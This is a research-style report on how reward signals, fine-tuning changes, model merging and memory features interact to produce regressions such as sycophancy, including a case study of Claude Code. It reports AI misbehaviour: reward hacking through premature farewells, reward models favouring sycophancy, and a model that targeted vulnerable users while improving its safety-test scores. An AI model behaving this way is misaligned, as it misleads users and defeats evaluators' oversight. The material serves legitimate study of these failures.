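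The farewells were a form of reward hacking. Because users often gave hearts at the end of pleasant conversations, the model with the highest Love weight began ending conversations that users had not finished. The Love score was poor at separating factual replies from false ones, but across ten earlier models it had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of Love reactions in A/B tests. An A/B test that counted only hearts would therefore have favoured the version with the worst helpfulness score.

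The experiment varied only one signal, so it can't show how two new signals would interact, and it didn't measure sycophancy. The estimate of the smaller gain in reactions is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 19%.

Shapira and colleagues measured how publicly available reward models score sycophantic replies. They used prompts in which the user signals a false belief, and for each one generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. On roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. The replies may have been less natural than those in ordinary use because the researchers had instructed the model to agree or disagree.

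They checked the scores by having a model write several replies to each prompt and keeping the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more replies increased sycophancy on prompts where agreement earned a higher reward and reduced it on the rest. A reward signal can therefore look harmless or even helpful in a test that averages over all prompts, while encouraging sycophancy on a third of them.

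Liu and colleagues show what adding a signal can do to an existing one. They trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model to write code, first with rewards for passing tests and for keeping correct answers short, and then with a third reward for code that runs without errors. These are the results with GRPO:

| Coding problems | Over the length limit, two rewards | Over the length limit, three rewards | Code with errors, two rewards | Code with errors, three rewards |
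|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apps | 5.2% | 11.2% | 25.0% | 20.3% |
| CodeContests | 14.2% | 19.3% | 14.1% | 3.9% |
| Codeforces | 18.1% | 16.9% | 7.0% | 2.5% |
| Taco | 11.8% | 14.7% | 37.7% | 30.0% |

Adding the error reward reduced errors on all four sets, but more answers broke the length limit on three of them. This is a regression from the two-reward model, although both models broke the limit far less often than the original, which did so on 74 to 83% of answers. Liu and colleagues did not train a version with the error reward but no length reward, so we can't tell from their results whether the two rewards interacted.

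*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes how, beyond some point, raising a reward model's score makes the real quality worse. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (2024), Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues asked whether that point moves when there are two rewards. They trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how much the reply's wording overlapped with the real next line, and the other measured whether the reply had the same intent as that line, such as asking a question.

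With either reward alone, quality rose and then fell. When the team fitted a surface to quality as a function of both scores, the peak was at a different pair of scores from the turning points found separately. The jointly estimated targets also worked better in later training than the separate ones. Reward strengths that are safe in separate tests may therefore be wrong for the combination.

The evidence is limited, however. No run reached the estimated peak, and "quality" was an average of automatic measures of wording and variety. The researchers deliberately chose measures that would decline under over-optimisation. Their result shows that the turning points can shift, but not how often they do in a modern chatbot.

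### Protecting one signal from the others

Giving the important signal more weight can do surprisingly little to fix this problem. In mathematics training, Liu and colleagues kept the weight on correct answers at 1 and lowered the weight on short ones from 1 to 0.75 and then to 0.5. On AIME, a set of competition problems, the share of answers over the length limit moved by at most 1.3 percentage points. It rose clearly only when the weight was lowered to 0.25. Keeping answers short was much easier to learn than getting them right, and training concentrated on the easier reward almost regardless of the weights.

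*GDPO* proposes normalising each reward separately before adding them, which preserves more of the differences between responses. With this method, the new error reward in the coding experiment raised length violations on two of the four sets instead of three. However, dividing by a signal's own standard deviation can turn tiny, meaningless differences in its scores into large ones. Leaving out the division is also risky. On the tool-use task, GRPO without the division left the smaller model with no correctly formatted answers, compared with 76% under ordinary GRPO.

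A stronger protection is to count one reward only when another has reached a minimum. In the dilution example, suppose the new signals, A and B, count only for responses that score high enough on the primary signal, and the flattering answer does not. The flattering answer then gets nothing from A or B. If the honest answer scores zero on both, it leads by 0.4 even with all three signals in use.

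Liu and colleagues tried this by rewarding short answers only if they were correct. The figures are for AIME:

| Training method | Accuracy, ordinary length reward | Accuracy, conditional length reward | Over the limit, ordinary | Over the limit, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 50.2% | 53.3% | 2.1% | 29.2% |
| GDPO | 53.1% | 57.7% | 0.2% | 12.3% |

Protecting one goal improved it but made the other worse, especially under GRPO. The method also needs a reliable test of whether the minimum has been met. Mathematical answers can be checked for correctness, but a chatbot's primary signal may itself be a fallible reward model. For example, Han and colleagues suggest optimising for Love reactions only when helpfulness is high, but they had not tried it.

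Moskovitz and colleagues adjust the weights during training instead. They give each reward $i$ a target $\theta_i$ and solve

$$\max_\pi \min_{\mu \geq 0} \; v_0 + \sum_i \mu_i (v_i - \theta_i)$$

where $v_i$ is the average reward the model currently earns from signal $i$, and $v_0$ favours staying close to the starting model. The weight $\mu_i$ rises while a reward is below its target and falls once the reward exceeds it. Applied to a chatbot, a floor under the primary signal would automatically increase its weight whenever new signals began to push it aside. Two versions of the method beat ordinary training with fixed weights, and the one they trained for three times as long was also more stable.

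Finding the right targets took ten preliminary runs, and setting them 10% too high or too low made the results worse. Searching within a single run reduced the total computation but still required repeated checks against the true measure of quality. A company with no measure of sycophancy couldn't make those checks. A floor on an average also allows a model to become more sycophantic on some prompts if it improves enough on others. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) instead trains for the worst case among possible true rewards that have a given correlation with the proxy, but the developer has to choose that correlation.

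Shapira and colleagues propose a more targeted correction, which subtracts a penalty from any reply that agrees with a false belief. In the notation used here, the smallest penalty that stops sycophancy from rising on a given prompt is

$$\lambda^* = \max\left\{0,\; \beta \log \frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

where $m_1$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the starting model's agreeing replies and $m_0$ is the same average over its correcting replies. The penalty has to match the whole bundle. If the gushing and mild replies in the earlier example all agree with a false belief, each signal alone calls for a penalty of $\beta \log 3$. But adding those two penalties cancels only a ninefold increase in the odds, and the signals together produce a thirteenfold one.

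The correction is still theoretical, although the paper cites earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy. It depends on a detector that can recognise both stated and implied agreement, and training may teach the model to agree in ways the detector misses. It also uses the starting model as its baseline, so it would not reduce any sycophancy that model already had.

An added safeguard can make the problem harder to see. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small Llama model on ratings from simulated users, some of whom rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when only 2% of the users did so, the model learned to recognise them from context and treated the rest normally. When the team mixed safety examples into the training, the harmful behaviour fell only a little, but the model did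 better on safety tests. The users were artificial and some of the scenarios were unrealistic, but a company that combined a feedback signal with extra safety data could still see its test scores improve while most of the harm remained.

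## Fine-tuning changes that interfere in shared weights

Two changes can interfere even if neither touches the reward signals. Training a chatbot on medical questions and training it on friendlier conversations both adjust the same weights, though they may look like separate projects. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) sums up the problem as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". If one of a model's input signals changes, retraining may alter how much the model relies on all the others. The paper applies the principle to training settings and data selection too. The principle doesn't predict how large the side effects will be or whether they will do harm.

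A little calculus gives a better idea. Suppose change A moves the weights from $\theta_0$ by $\Delta_A$, change B moves them by $\Delta_B$, and $L$ is the error on some test. If both moves are small, the interaction from adding them is approximately

$$I \approx \Delta_A^{\top} H \, \Delta_B$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the error curves as the weights move. The straight-line effects of the two moves drop out of $I$ because they simply add. Interaction comes from the curvature.

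As an invented example, take a single weight $w$, now at 0, and an error of $(w-1)^2$.

| Changes applied | Weight | Error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.00 |
| A | 1.2 | 0.04 |
| B | 1.1 | 0.01 |
| A and B, added in full | 2.3 | 1.69 |

Each change alone almost removes the error, but together they overshoot and leave it higher than before. The interaction is $1.69 - 0.04 - 0.01 + 1.00 = 2.64$. Changes can therefore cause a regression even when they push a weight in the same direction, as these do. Whether they overshoot in practice depends on how the team combines them. The team can mix the datasets in one training run, train on one dataset after the other, or train two models separately and add their weight changes.

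### Mixing datasets in one run

Training on a mixture of both datasets recalculates the gradient, the direction in which the error rises fastest, at every step. In the example, once the weight reached 1, neither dataset would push it much further. *Model Merging* (2026) similarly contrasts joint training, which lets tasks share knowledge in a coordinated way, with separate fine-tuning, which can produce changes that overlap destructively.

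Mixed datasets can still conflict. Let $g_A$ and $g_B$ be the gradients of the error on each dataset. A training step of size $\eta$ that follows both changes the error on A's data by about

$$-\eta\,(\lVert g_A \rVert^2 + g_A \cdot g_B)$$

If $g_A = (1, 2)$ and $g_B = (1, -4)$, then $\lVert g_A \rVert^2 = 5$ and $g_A \cdot g_B = -7$. The combined step raises the error on A's data by $2\eta$, although a step on A's data alone would have lowered it by $5\eta$. To this approximation the two datasets do not interact, because B raises the error on A's data by $7\eta$ whether or not A is present. The team could therefore detect the problem by running A's test on the model trained on B alone.

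Some datasets contradict each other, for instance when one trains the model to ask a clarifying question and another trains it to answer the same request immediately. *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn* (2026) describes a method that detects potentially conflicting examples and puts them in separate training batches. On mixed-domain data, this raised the score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 82.3% to 85.1% and worked better than deleting the conflicting examples. However, the experiment compares two ways of batching the same mixture, so it doesn't measure an interaction.

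Adding data also changes the proportions of the training mixture. Suppose 10,000 of 100,000 training examples teach a model to correct users' mistakes. If a team adds 100,000 other examples and trains for the same number of steps, the share of correcting examples falls from 10% to 5%. With two such additions, it falls to 3.3%. This combined fall of 6.7 percentage points is smaller than the sum of the two separate falls, 10 points, so dilution does not by itself imply a harmful interaction. It could cause one if the model still corrected mistakes reliably at 5% but rarely did at 3.3%. Such an abrupt change is plausible, since *Learning Task Mixtures from Task Affinities* (2025) cites earlier work in which small changes in a mixture led to large swings in accuracy.

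### Training in sequence

When a team trains a model on A and then on B, training on B can overwrite what the model learned from A if B's data has no examples that use it. This problem is known as forgetting. Training on A can also change what the model learns from B, because the gradients for B depend on the weights left by training on A.

Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues (2024), in *Composable Interventions for Language Models*, made an early systematic study of how successive changes to a model combine. They tested 417 combinations of methods from three groups, mainly on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3:

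- Knowledge editing changes particular facts. They used ordinary fine-tuning, LoRA (which trains a small set of added weights) and MEMIT, a specialised editing method.
- Compression makes a model cheaper to run. Wanda and SparseGPT set some weights to zero, while GPTQ and AWQ store weights with fewer bits.
- Unlearning removes hazardous knowledge. Gradient ascent makes the unwanted text less likely, gradient difference also tries to preserve unrelated predictions, and RMU disturbs the model's internal representation of the hazardous topics.

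They applied each pair in both orders and calculated two scores. At fixed settings, if $\kappa_{AB}$ is the success of a change when A comes first, and $\kappa_{BA}$ its success when B comes first, then

$$\text{order-free error} = 1 - \max(\kappa_{AB}, \kappa_{BA}), \qquad \text{order sensitivity} = |\kappa_{AB} - \kappa_{BA}|$$

Order-free error doesn't measure interaction because it doesn't subtract the changes' separate effects. Order sensitivity is more informative because adding the separate effects gives the same prediction for both orders. If the results differ, at least one order must involve an interaction, whatever scale the results are measured on.

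The two scores measure how well the edits succeeded in each order, where 1 is perfect. Pruning removed 25% of the weights, and GPTQ and AWQ used 4 bits per weight.

| Editing method | Combined with | Better order | Worse order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | GPTQ | 0.79 | 0.43 |
| LoRA | GPTQ | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| LoRA | AWQ | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| MEMIT | Wanda | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| Fine-tuning | Gradient difference | 0.99 | 0.32 |
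| LoRA | Gradient ascent | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| LoRA | RMU | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The gradient-ascent result is less remarkable than it looks because that method badly damages the whole model. Even in the better order, the model edited with LoRA scored only 36% on MMLU, a general knowledge test where guessing scores 25%. The other differences are harder to dismiss. No single order was best. Editing generally worked better before GPTQ but after AWQ, and pruning usually did less damage before editing than after it.

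Much of this did not show up in MMLU scores. Swapping the order of MEMIT and Wanda changed edit success by 0.24 but left the MMLU score essentially the same, so a company that relied on a general test could conclude that the order didn't matter. However, these were narrow changes to fairly small models, and most of them are unlike a full round of post-training. Kolbeinsson and colleagues also did not test for anything like sycophancy.

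### Adding separately trained weights

A team can also fine-tune two copies of a model and combine them without further training. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) defines a task vector as the fine-tuned weights minus the original ones. Two task vectors, $\tau_A = \theta_A - \theta_0$ and $\tau_B = \theta_B - \theta_0$, combine as

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_0 + \lambda(\tau_A + \tau_B)$$

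The team chooses the scaling factor $\lambda$ by testing merged models on held-out data. The order in which the changes are added doesn't matter, since $\tau_A + \tau_B$ and $\tau_B + \tau_A$ are the same, but the changes can still interact. In the one-weight example, $\lambda = 1$ reproduces the overshoot, while $\lambda = 0.5$ puts the weight at 1.15 and reduces the error to about 0.02. Scaling can't help when the changes cancel. If A raises a weight by 0.8 and B lowers it by 0.8, the scaled sum is zero for any $\lambda$, and both lose what they gained from that weight.

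Researchers call such disagreements sign conflicts, and usually don't count very small changes. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that sign conflicts correlated strongly with worse merged models in earlier work. This finding led to TIES-Merging, which discards the smallest changes, picks a sign for each weight, and merges only the changes with that sign. Reinforcement learning may cause fewer conflicts than supervised fine-tuning. *Enough is as good as a feast* (2026) reports lower conflict rates between models trained by reinforcement learning, particularly among the weights that changed most.

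Removing sign conflicts has not reliably produced better models. In *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025) merged publicly available fine-tuned versions of four Llama and Qwen models, using 12 versions of each. The versions had varied and sometimes conflicting purposes, so they resemble a company's changes more closely than a set of separate skills would. Of six merging methods, only plain addition reliably improved on the original model, generally by less than 1% on average across 16 benchmarks. TIES-Merging stayed close to the original's performance. This is partly to be expected, because Hitit and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.1 for TIES-Merging and 1 for plain addition. An average could also hide a regression on one of the benchmarks.

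Researchers also disagree about whether sign conflicts are the right thing to measure. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026) cites a study in which incompatible internal representations predicted the collapse of merged models, but conflicts between weights did not. *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes measuring how much the task vectors differ. By this measure, two identical task vectors have zero interference, whatever their effect, so it would give no warning if two changes had both pushed the weights towards flattery in the same way.

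Adding task vectors works best when each one affects only the inputs it was trained for. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, call this weight disentanglement and identify it as the crucial factor in making addition work for models that handle images and text. They strengthened it by fine-tuning a linear approximation of the model, in which outputs change in proportion to changes in the weights. Disentanglement is easy to imagine for skills such as recognising cars and reading handwriting, but much less plausible for two changes to a chatbot's general manner, since both are meant to affect almost every conversation.

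Zhu, Li and Cai (2026), in *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?*, measured directly how far addition fails in language models. If $p_0$, $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the probabilities that the original and the two fine-tuned models assign to a possible next token (a word or part of one), the prediction without interaction is

$$p_{\text{add}} \propto \frac{p_A \, p_B}{p_0}$$

This is the two-change formula from the first section with $I$ set to zero, applied to log-probabilities before rescaling them to sum to 1. They compared the prediction with the merged model's actual probabilities and divided the discrepancy by the merged model's distance from the original. A ratio of zero means the effects add exactly.

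For a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on code prompts, the ratio was 2.5% for coding combined with mathematics and 8.5% for coding combined with safety. Two coding models trained from different random seeds had the highest ratio, 9.3%. Merging them doubles a movement in roughly one direction, so the high ratio may reflect the overshoot in the one-weight example. The effects of most pairs were close to additive, but the ratio varied greatly with the prompts. For safety combined with translation, it was 3.8% on mathematics prompts and 38.7% on summarisation prompts.

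The ratio also depended on the format of the prompt. On one set of coding problems, the ratio for coding and safety exceeded the ratio for coding and mathematics by 6.9 percentage points. When Zhu and colleagues put the same problems into the instruction template used in training, the gap shrank to 0.3 points. In a chat template the fine-tuning had not used, it was 12.5 points. According to a companion study they cite, the shrinkage comes from the denominator, because the training template makes the fine-tuned models differ much more from the original, so the same discrepancy becomes a smaller fraction. The small ratio may be accurate for people who use the model through the training template, but a test in that template is a poor guide to prompts in other formats.

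The ratio measures how far the changes' combined effect on the first token of a reply differs from the sum of their separate effects. It doesn't measure whether the merged model is less safe. Tests of the finished code were too imprecise to determine whether the interactions affected its quality. Zhu and colleagues also found that simple summaries of the weights did not predict which pairs would interact most, so a team would still have to test the merged model.

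### When an improved component makes the next one worse

Changes to models with separate weights can also interfere if one model uses another's output. *Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) defines a self-defeating improvement as an update that improves an upstream model on its own test but worsens a downstream model, even after the team retrains that model on its new input.

Let $v$ be the upstream model, $w$ the trained downstream model and $\ell$ the downstream error. Wu and colleagues split the expected gap between $w$ and the best possible system, $w^*$, into three parts:

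$$\ell(w \circ v) - \ell(w^*) = \underbrace{\ell(w^\dagger \circ v) - \ell(w^*)}_{\text{upstream error}} + \underbrace{\ell(w^\dagger_{\mathcal{H}} \circ v) - \ell(w^\dagger \circ v)}_{\text{approximation error}} + \underbrace{\ell(w \circ v) - \ell(w^\dagger_{\mathcal{H}} \circ v)}_{\text{estimation error}}$$

Here $w^\dagger$ is the best possible downstream model given $v$, and $w^\dagger_{\mathcal{H}}$ is the best model of the type the team has chosen to train. Upstream error means that $v$'s output lacks information the task needs. Approximation error means that the chosen type of model can't make full use of the output. Estimation error means that a model of that type could make better use of the output than the trained one does, perhaps because there was too little training data. An update to $v$ can increase any of these errors.

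They tested this on a system for self-driving cars. An upstream model estimates depth from a pair of camera images, and separate downstream models use the result to detect cars and pedestrians. The new depth model had a lower error on its own test, 1.21 compared with 1.28. These are the scores of the retrained detectors for locating objects in three dimensions, where higher is better:

| Detector | With the old depth model | With the new depth model |
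|---|---|---|
| Cars, Point-RCNN | 39.91 | 38.75 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet | 33.64 | 32.78 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | 34.42 | 27.64 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | 43.02 | 43.10 |

The new depth model was better at short range and worse at long range. Most cars in the data were far away, so Wu and colleagues attribute the car result to upstream error. The pedestrian test counted only people within 20 metres, where the new model was better, but training also included distant pedestrians, whose shapes had probably become noisier. When Wu and colleagues trained the detectors only on nearby pedestrians, the new depth model gave better results than the old one. For Point-RCNN, though, the score reached only 34.20, about the same as its starting score.

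In this report's terms, the car result is closer to an unmeasured harm than to an interaction between two changes. The team changed one model, and that model's own test didn't measure what the detectors needed.

Interaction between changes becomes possible when a downstream model uses two upstream models, $u$ and $v$. Let $R(u,v)$ be the lowest error any downstream model could achieve with them. The upstream compatibility error is

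$$R(u, v) - \min_{v'} R(u, v')$$

which is the cost of $v$ not being the best partner for $u$. Improving $u$ can change which partner would be best. In one of Wu and colleagues' toy examples, the improved $u$ makes exactly the same predictions as $v$, and the downstream model loses the extra information that the old $u$ had provided.

An invented example shows how this could affect a reward signal. Three automatic graders judge 100 chatbot replies by majority vote. Each grader is wrong about 20 replies, and graders 1 and 2 share 10 of their mistakes. One team improves grader 1 and another improves grader 2, so each is now wrong about only 15. But both teams used the same flawed new data, so the new graders are wrong about the same 15 replies, all of which the old graders had judged correctly.

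| Graders in use | Wrong majority decisions |
|---|---|
| All old | 10 |
| New grader 1 only | 0 |
| New grader 2 only | 0 |
| Both new | 15 |

Each improvement removes every wrong decision when tested alone, but together they make the system worse. Sculley and colleagues warned of this in systems that combine several models, where improving one model can reduce the system's accuracy if the remaining errors become more correlated. The experiment on cars and pedestrians did not test this combined effect because it changed only one upstream model.

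### A reward model as the upstream component

A chatbot trained by reinforcement learning learns from the scores its reward model gives its replies. Developers usually judge reward models by accuracy, the share of reply pairs they rank correctly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a more accurate reward model can train a chatbot more slowly than a less accurate one. If a reward model ranks every pair correctly but gives nearly the same score to all the replies the chatbot is likely to produce, training only weakly favors the better ones. They prove that the time needed to achieve a given improvement is at least proportional to the variance of the scores raised to the power −1/3. A thousandfold fall in variance therefore makes this minimum ten times as long.

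The main experiment used several reward models to train Pythia, a 2.8-billion-parameter language model. A large existing reward model stood in for people's true preferences, and its scores served as the true reward. One of the reward models used in training ranked replies exactly as the large model did but compressed the differences between scores, so its scores had a variance of only 0.111. The others ranked only 59 to 66% of pairs of Pythia's own replies correctly, but their scores had variances of 0.314 to 0.630. The perfectly accurate model produced slower gains in true reward than less accurate ones. After one pass through the training data, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with score variance and −0.28 with accuracy on Pythia's own replies.

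Accuracy still matters because, with longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the less accurate reward models and could fall as Pythia learned to exploit their mistakes. Slower improvement is not itself a regression, but if a company trains for a fixed time on several signals, replacing one signal's reward model with a more accurate one could weaken that signal's influence, even if the signal keeps the same weight.

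Razin and colleagues also found that the best reward model depends on the model it trains. Variance depends on both models, because a reward model may separate one chatbot's likely replies clearly and give nearly equal scores to another's. When they used four public reward models to train several Pythia and Llama models, no single reward model produced the highest true reward for all of them. If one team replaces the reward model while another changes the fine-tuning that comes before reinforcement learning, each may therefore have tested its change with the old version of the other model, which the release no longer includes.

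## Memory and prompt changes that alter what the model reads

Changes to memory or the system prompt alter the text the model reads without changing its weights. In the notation used for reward signals, $\pi(y \mid x)$, training changes $\pi$, while these changes alter the prompt $x$. Changing the default reasoning length also works partly by changing the text the model reads, because the model reads its own reasoning before it writes the reply.

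Testing a model on questions alone therefore shows how it handles inputs that differ from those in the product. The difference can affect every conversation. According to *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026), extracted system prompts suggest that assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini usually place the same list of memories at the start of each conversation, whatever the user asks.

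### Comparing both models with memory on and off

To find out whether a new model interacts with memory, a team needs four scores. These are invented rates of flattery:

| | Memory off | Memory on |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 2% | 4% |
| New model | 3% | 12% |

The new model flatters users more often than the old one, by 1 percentage point without memory and 8 points with it. The interaction is $12 - 4 - 3 + 2 = 7$ points, and it is also positive in log-odds. If 60% of conversations use memory, the average rise is $0.4 \times 1 + 0.6 \times 8 = 5.2$ points, about five times the rise measured without memory.

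A model with new weights could respond more strongly to memory if training had rewarded it for pleasing recognisable kinds of user. Williams and colleagues trained a model that learned to identify, from context, the few users who rewarded harmful encouragement, and a memory store supplies that kind of context in advance.

The "memory on" test condition needs stored facts like those of real users, since an empty store changes little. Adding a condition with unrelated text of the same length also helps. If that text raises flattery as much as the memories do, the memories' content is not the cause.

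### Does stored information make models more sycophantic?

The most natural data come from *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025). For two weeks, 38 US college students used a chatbot based on GPT 4.1 Mini for their ordinary text queries, making about 90 queries each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, adapted from posts on a Reddit forum whose readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong. GPT-4o judged the replies, and agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 81.5% of a sample.

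Each model answered without context, with a participant's past conversations, and with a memory profile distilled from those conversations. The last two columns give the change from the first in percentage points:

| Model | Sycophantic without context | With past conversations | With memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |
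| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | not significant |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |

These differences mean that model choice and memory interact. In a test without context, switching from GPT 5.1 to Gemini 2.5 Pro would lower the rate by 11 points. With memory profiles, Gemini's rate is about 75%, while GPT 5.1's stays near 41% if its non-significant change was small, so the same switch would raise the rate by roughly 30 points. These calculations are approximate because the regression behind the estimates also controlled for participants' gender and politics and for how well a model understood them. The two models are also competitors rather than successive versions of one product.

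When Jain and colleagues replaced the students' conversations with unrelated synthetic ones about facts and writing tasks, sycophancy still rose by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout, 9 in Gemini and 5 in GPT 4.1 Mini. For these three models, some of the effect of past conversations may come simply from the longer input.

The memory profiles came with an instruction to personalise the reply, and the team suspects that this instruction mattered more than the facts about the user. Their experiment didn't vary the two separately. A later one did. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, generated conversations in which a simulated user expresses a misconception, then put a related question to the model in a new prompt. They counted how often the model abandoned an answer it had got right without context and chose the wrong one the user's belief pointed to. On moral questions,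 the rates were as follows:

| What the model reads about the earlier conversation | Minimal prompt | Prompt used for memories |
|---|---|---|
| The full conversation | 12.6% | 21.4% |
| Extracted memories | 27.7% | 31.2% |

Both parts of the memory feature did harm on their own. Extracting memories added 15.1 points and the memory prompt added 8.8. Together they added 18.6, which is less than the sum of their separate effects, so the interaction is −5.3 points. It is also negative in log-odds. On science questions the interaction is −0.6 points. Bensal and colleagues give no intervals for these rates, so the interaction could be noise, but these results don't suggest that the two parts made each other worse.

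They also tested three commercial memory products with five models. For GPT-5.2 on moral questions, sycophancy was 5.7% when the model read the earlier conversation in full, but 18.1% with Zep, 34.3% with MemOS and 41.2% with Mem0. On science and medical questions, the rates stayed between 1% and 4%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 1.6% with the full conversation to 40.2% with Mem0. A test without a memory product would therefore rank Claude Sonnet 4.6 well ahead of GPT-5.2, although the two were almost equal with Mem0.

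The likely reason is that the extraction step tends to keep what the user said and drop the assistant's corrections. When the simulated assistant criticised the user's belief instead of supporting it, sycophancy on moral questions fell from 24.8% to 15.7% with Zep, but only from 43.7% to 42.1% with Mem0. If the user then admitted the mistake, the rate with Mem0 dropped to 6.9%. Memories of correct beliefs also helped models correct answers they had initially got wrong, so memory seems to make models follow the user whether the user is right or wrong.

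Replacing Mem0's extraction step with a prose summary that preserved both sides of the conversation cut sycophancy on moral questions from 41.0% to 12.8%. Accuracy on a separate recall test rose slightly, from 73.6% to 75.7%. A "memory on" test therefore applies only to the memory system it uses, and a company that rewrites its extraction step would have to repeat the test.

*PersistBench* reports much higher figures. The median model among 18 failed on 97.8% of the sycophancy cases, while the tested version of GPT-4o failed on 88% and GPT-5.2 had the lowest rate, 59%. These figures do not estimate how often users encounter the problem, because Pulipaka and colleagues used a search procedure that favoured pairs of memories and questions on which models failed, and counted a case as failed if any one of three replies was sycophantic. But they report that switching memory off reduced the failures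 substantially.

The attempted remedies show why a company might accept some of this risk. Giving the model only memories that were more than 60% similar to the question reduced sycophancy failures from 88% to 14%, but raised failures from 20% to 97% on questions that needed a memory.

Ordinary tests of a memory feature are unlikely to reveal the harm. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined four existing memory benchmarks and found that their scores mostly reflected whether the system had retrieved the right information. In its own test, models answered factual questions with and without a remembered remark that pointed to a wrong answer. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the most affected of three models, gave the suggested wrong answer 52.3% of the time with the remark and 24.3% without it. The remark lowered its accuracy from 56.1% to 40.2%. For this model, successfully retrieving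 the memory caused many of the errors.

### How this bears on OpenAI's statement about memory

In May 2025 OpenAI said that memory had made the effects of sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad increase. Later studies support the first claim. They also provide some evidence of a broad increase, though less than their largest numbers suggest. In three of the studies, researchers chose memories that could mislead the model. Jain and colleagues instead used whatever the students had happened to discuss, and still found that memory profiles increased sycophancy in three of five models. However, agreeing with the user was wrong on all of their advice questions, and they built their own memory profiles because researchers could not access the commercial features through the companies' APIs.

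None of this shows that memory contributed to the GPT-4o regression. ChatGPT already had memory before the update, so a steady effect of memory would have been present in the old version too. Memory could explain the regression only if the update changed the memory feature or the new weights responded more strongly to memories. The first is possible, because OpenAI listed memory among the candidate improvements. The second would be an interaction, and comparing both models with memory on and off would reveal it, but OpenAI has published no such comparison.

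### Three changes to Claude Code

The Claude Code case of March and April 2026 has better records, because Anthropic published dates for each change. The prompt line that the first section described was the last of three changes behind a month of complaints about quality:

| Change | Shipped | Undone | Models affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March | 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
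| Deletion of earlier reasoning, with a bug | 26 March | 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Word limit in the system prompt | 16 April | 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

The first change lowered the default effort from high to medium. At high effort, the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the program appeared frozen. Internal tests had found that medium effort made the model slightly less intelligent but much faster on most tasks, and Anthropic had accepted that loss. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic added notices explaining how to change the setting, but most people kept the default. Anthropic eventually restored the higher effort and called the change "the wrong tradeoff".

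The second change was meant to make resuming an old session cheaper. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation so the model can later read why it made each edit. The system also caches recent text to make repeated requests cheaper, but the cache expires when a session is idle. Anthropic decided that if a session had been idle for more than an hour, the software would delete the old reasoning once, so that there would be less text to process when the session resumed.

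After the first long pause in a session, a bug made the software repeat the deletion on every turn, keeping only the latest block of reasoning. If the user sent a message while the model was using a tool, such as running a command, the software deleted even the reasoning behind the current task. The model kept working with less and less record of what it was trying to do, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. The repeated deletions also prevented the cache from working, which Anthropic believes is why some people reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

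The bug passed human and automated reviews, unit and end-to-end tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff, partly because it appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour. Two unrelated experiments also made it harder to detect. One, which ran only inside the company, concerned message queuing. The other changed how the program displayed the model's reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers could miss it even when they tested the version that customers had. They took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

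The third change responded to Opus 4.7's tendency to write at length. A new line in the prompt limited text between tool uses to 25 words and final replies to 100 words, unless the task needed more detail. The line passed weeks of internal tests, but Anthropic removed it after a broader set of evaluations found a 3% drop.

### Interaction and overlap in time

Anthropic writes that the combined effect looked like "broad, inconsistent degradation" because the three changes reached different users at different times. Complaints can accumulate this way even if no conversation is affected by more than one change.

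The word limit shipped six days after Anthropic had fixed the deletion bug and nine days after it had restored the higher effort, so it cannot have interacted with either problem, except perhaps for users who had not yet updated the program. Lower effort and the deletion bug could have interacted, because they affected the same two models and overlapped from 26 March to 7 April. A model that reasons less on each turn may depend more on its earlier reasoning, which would make the loss worse, or it may have less reasoning to lose. Anthropic gives no figures for sessions with one problem, both or neither.

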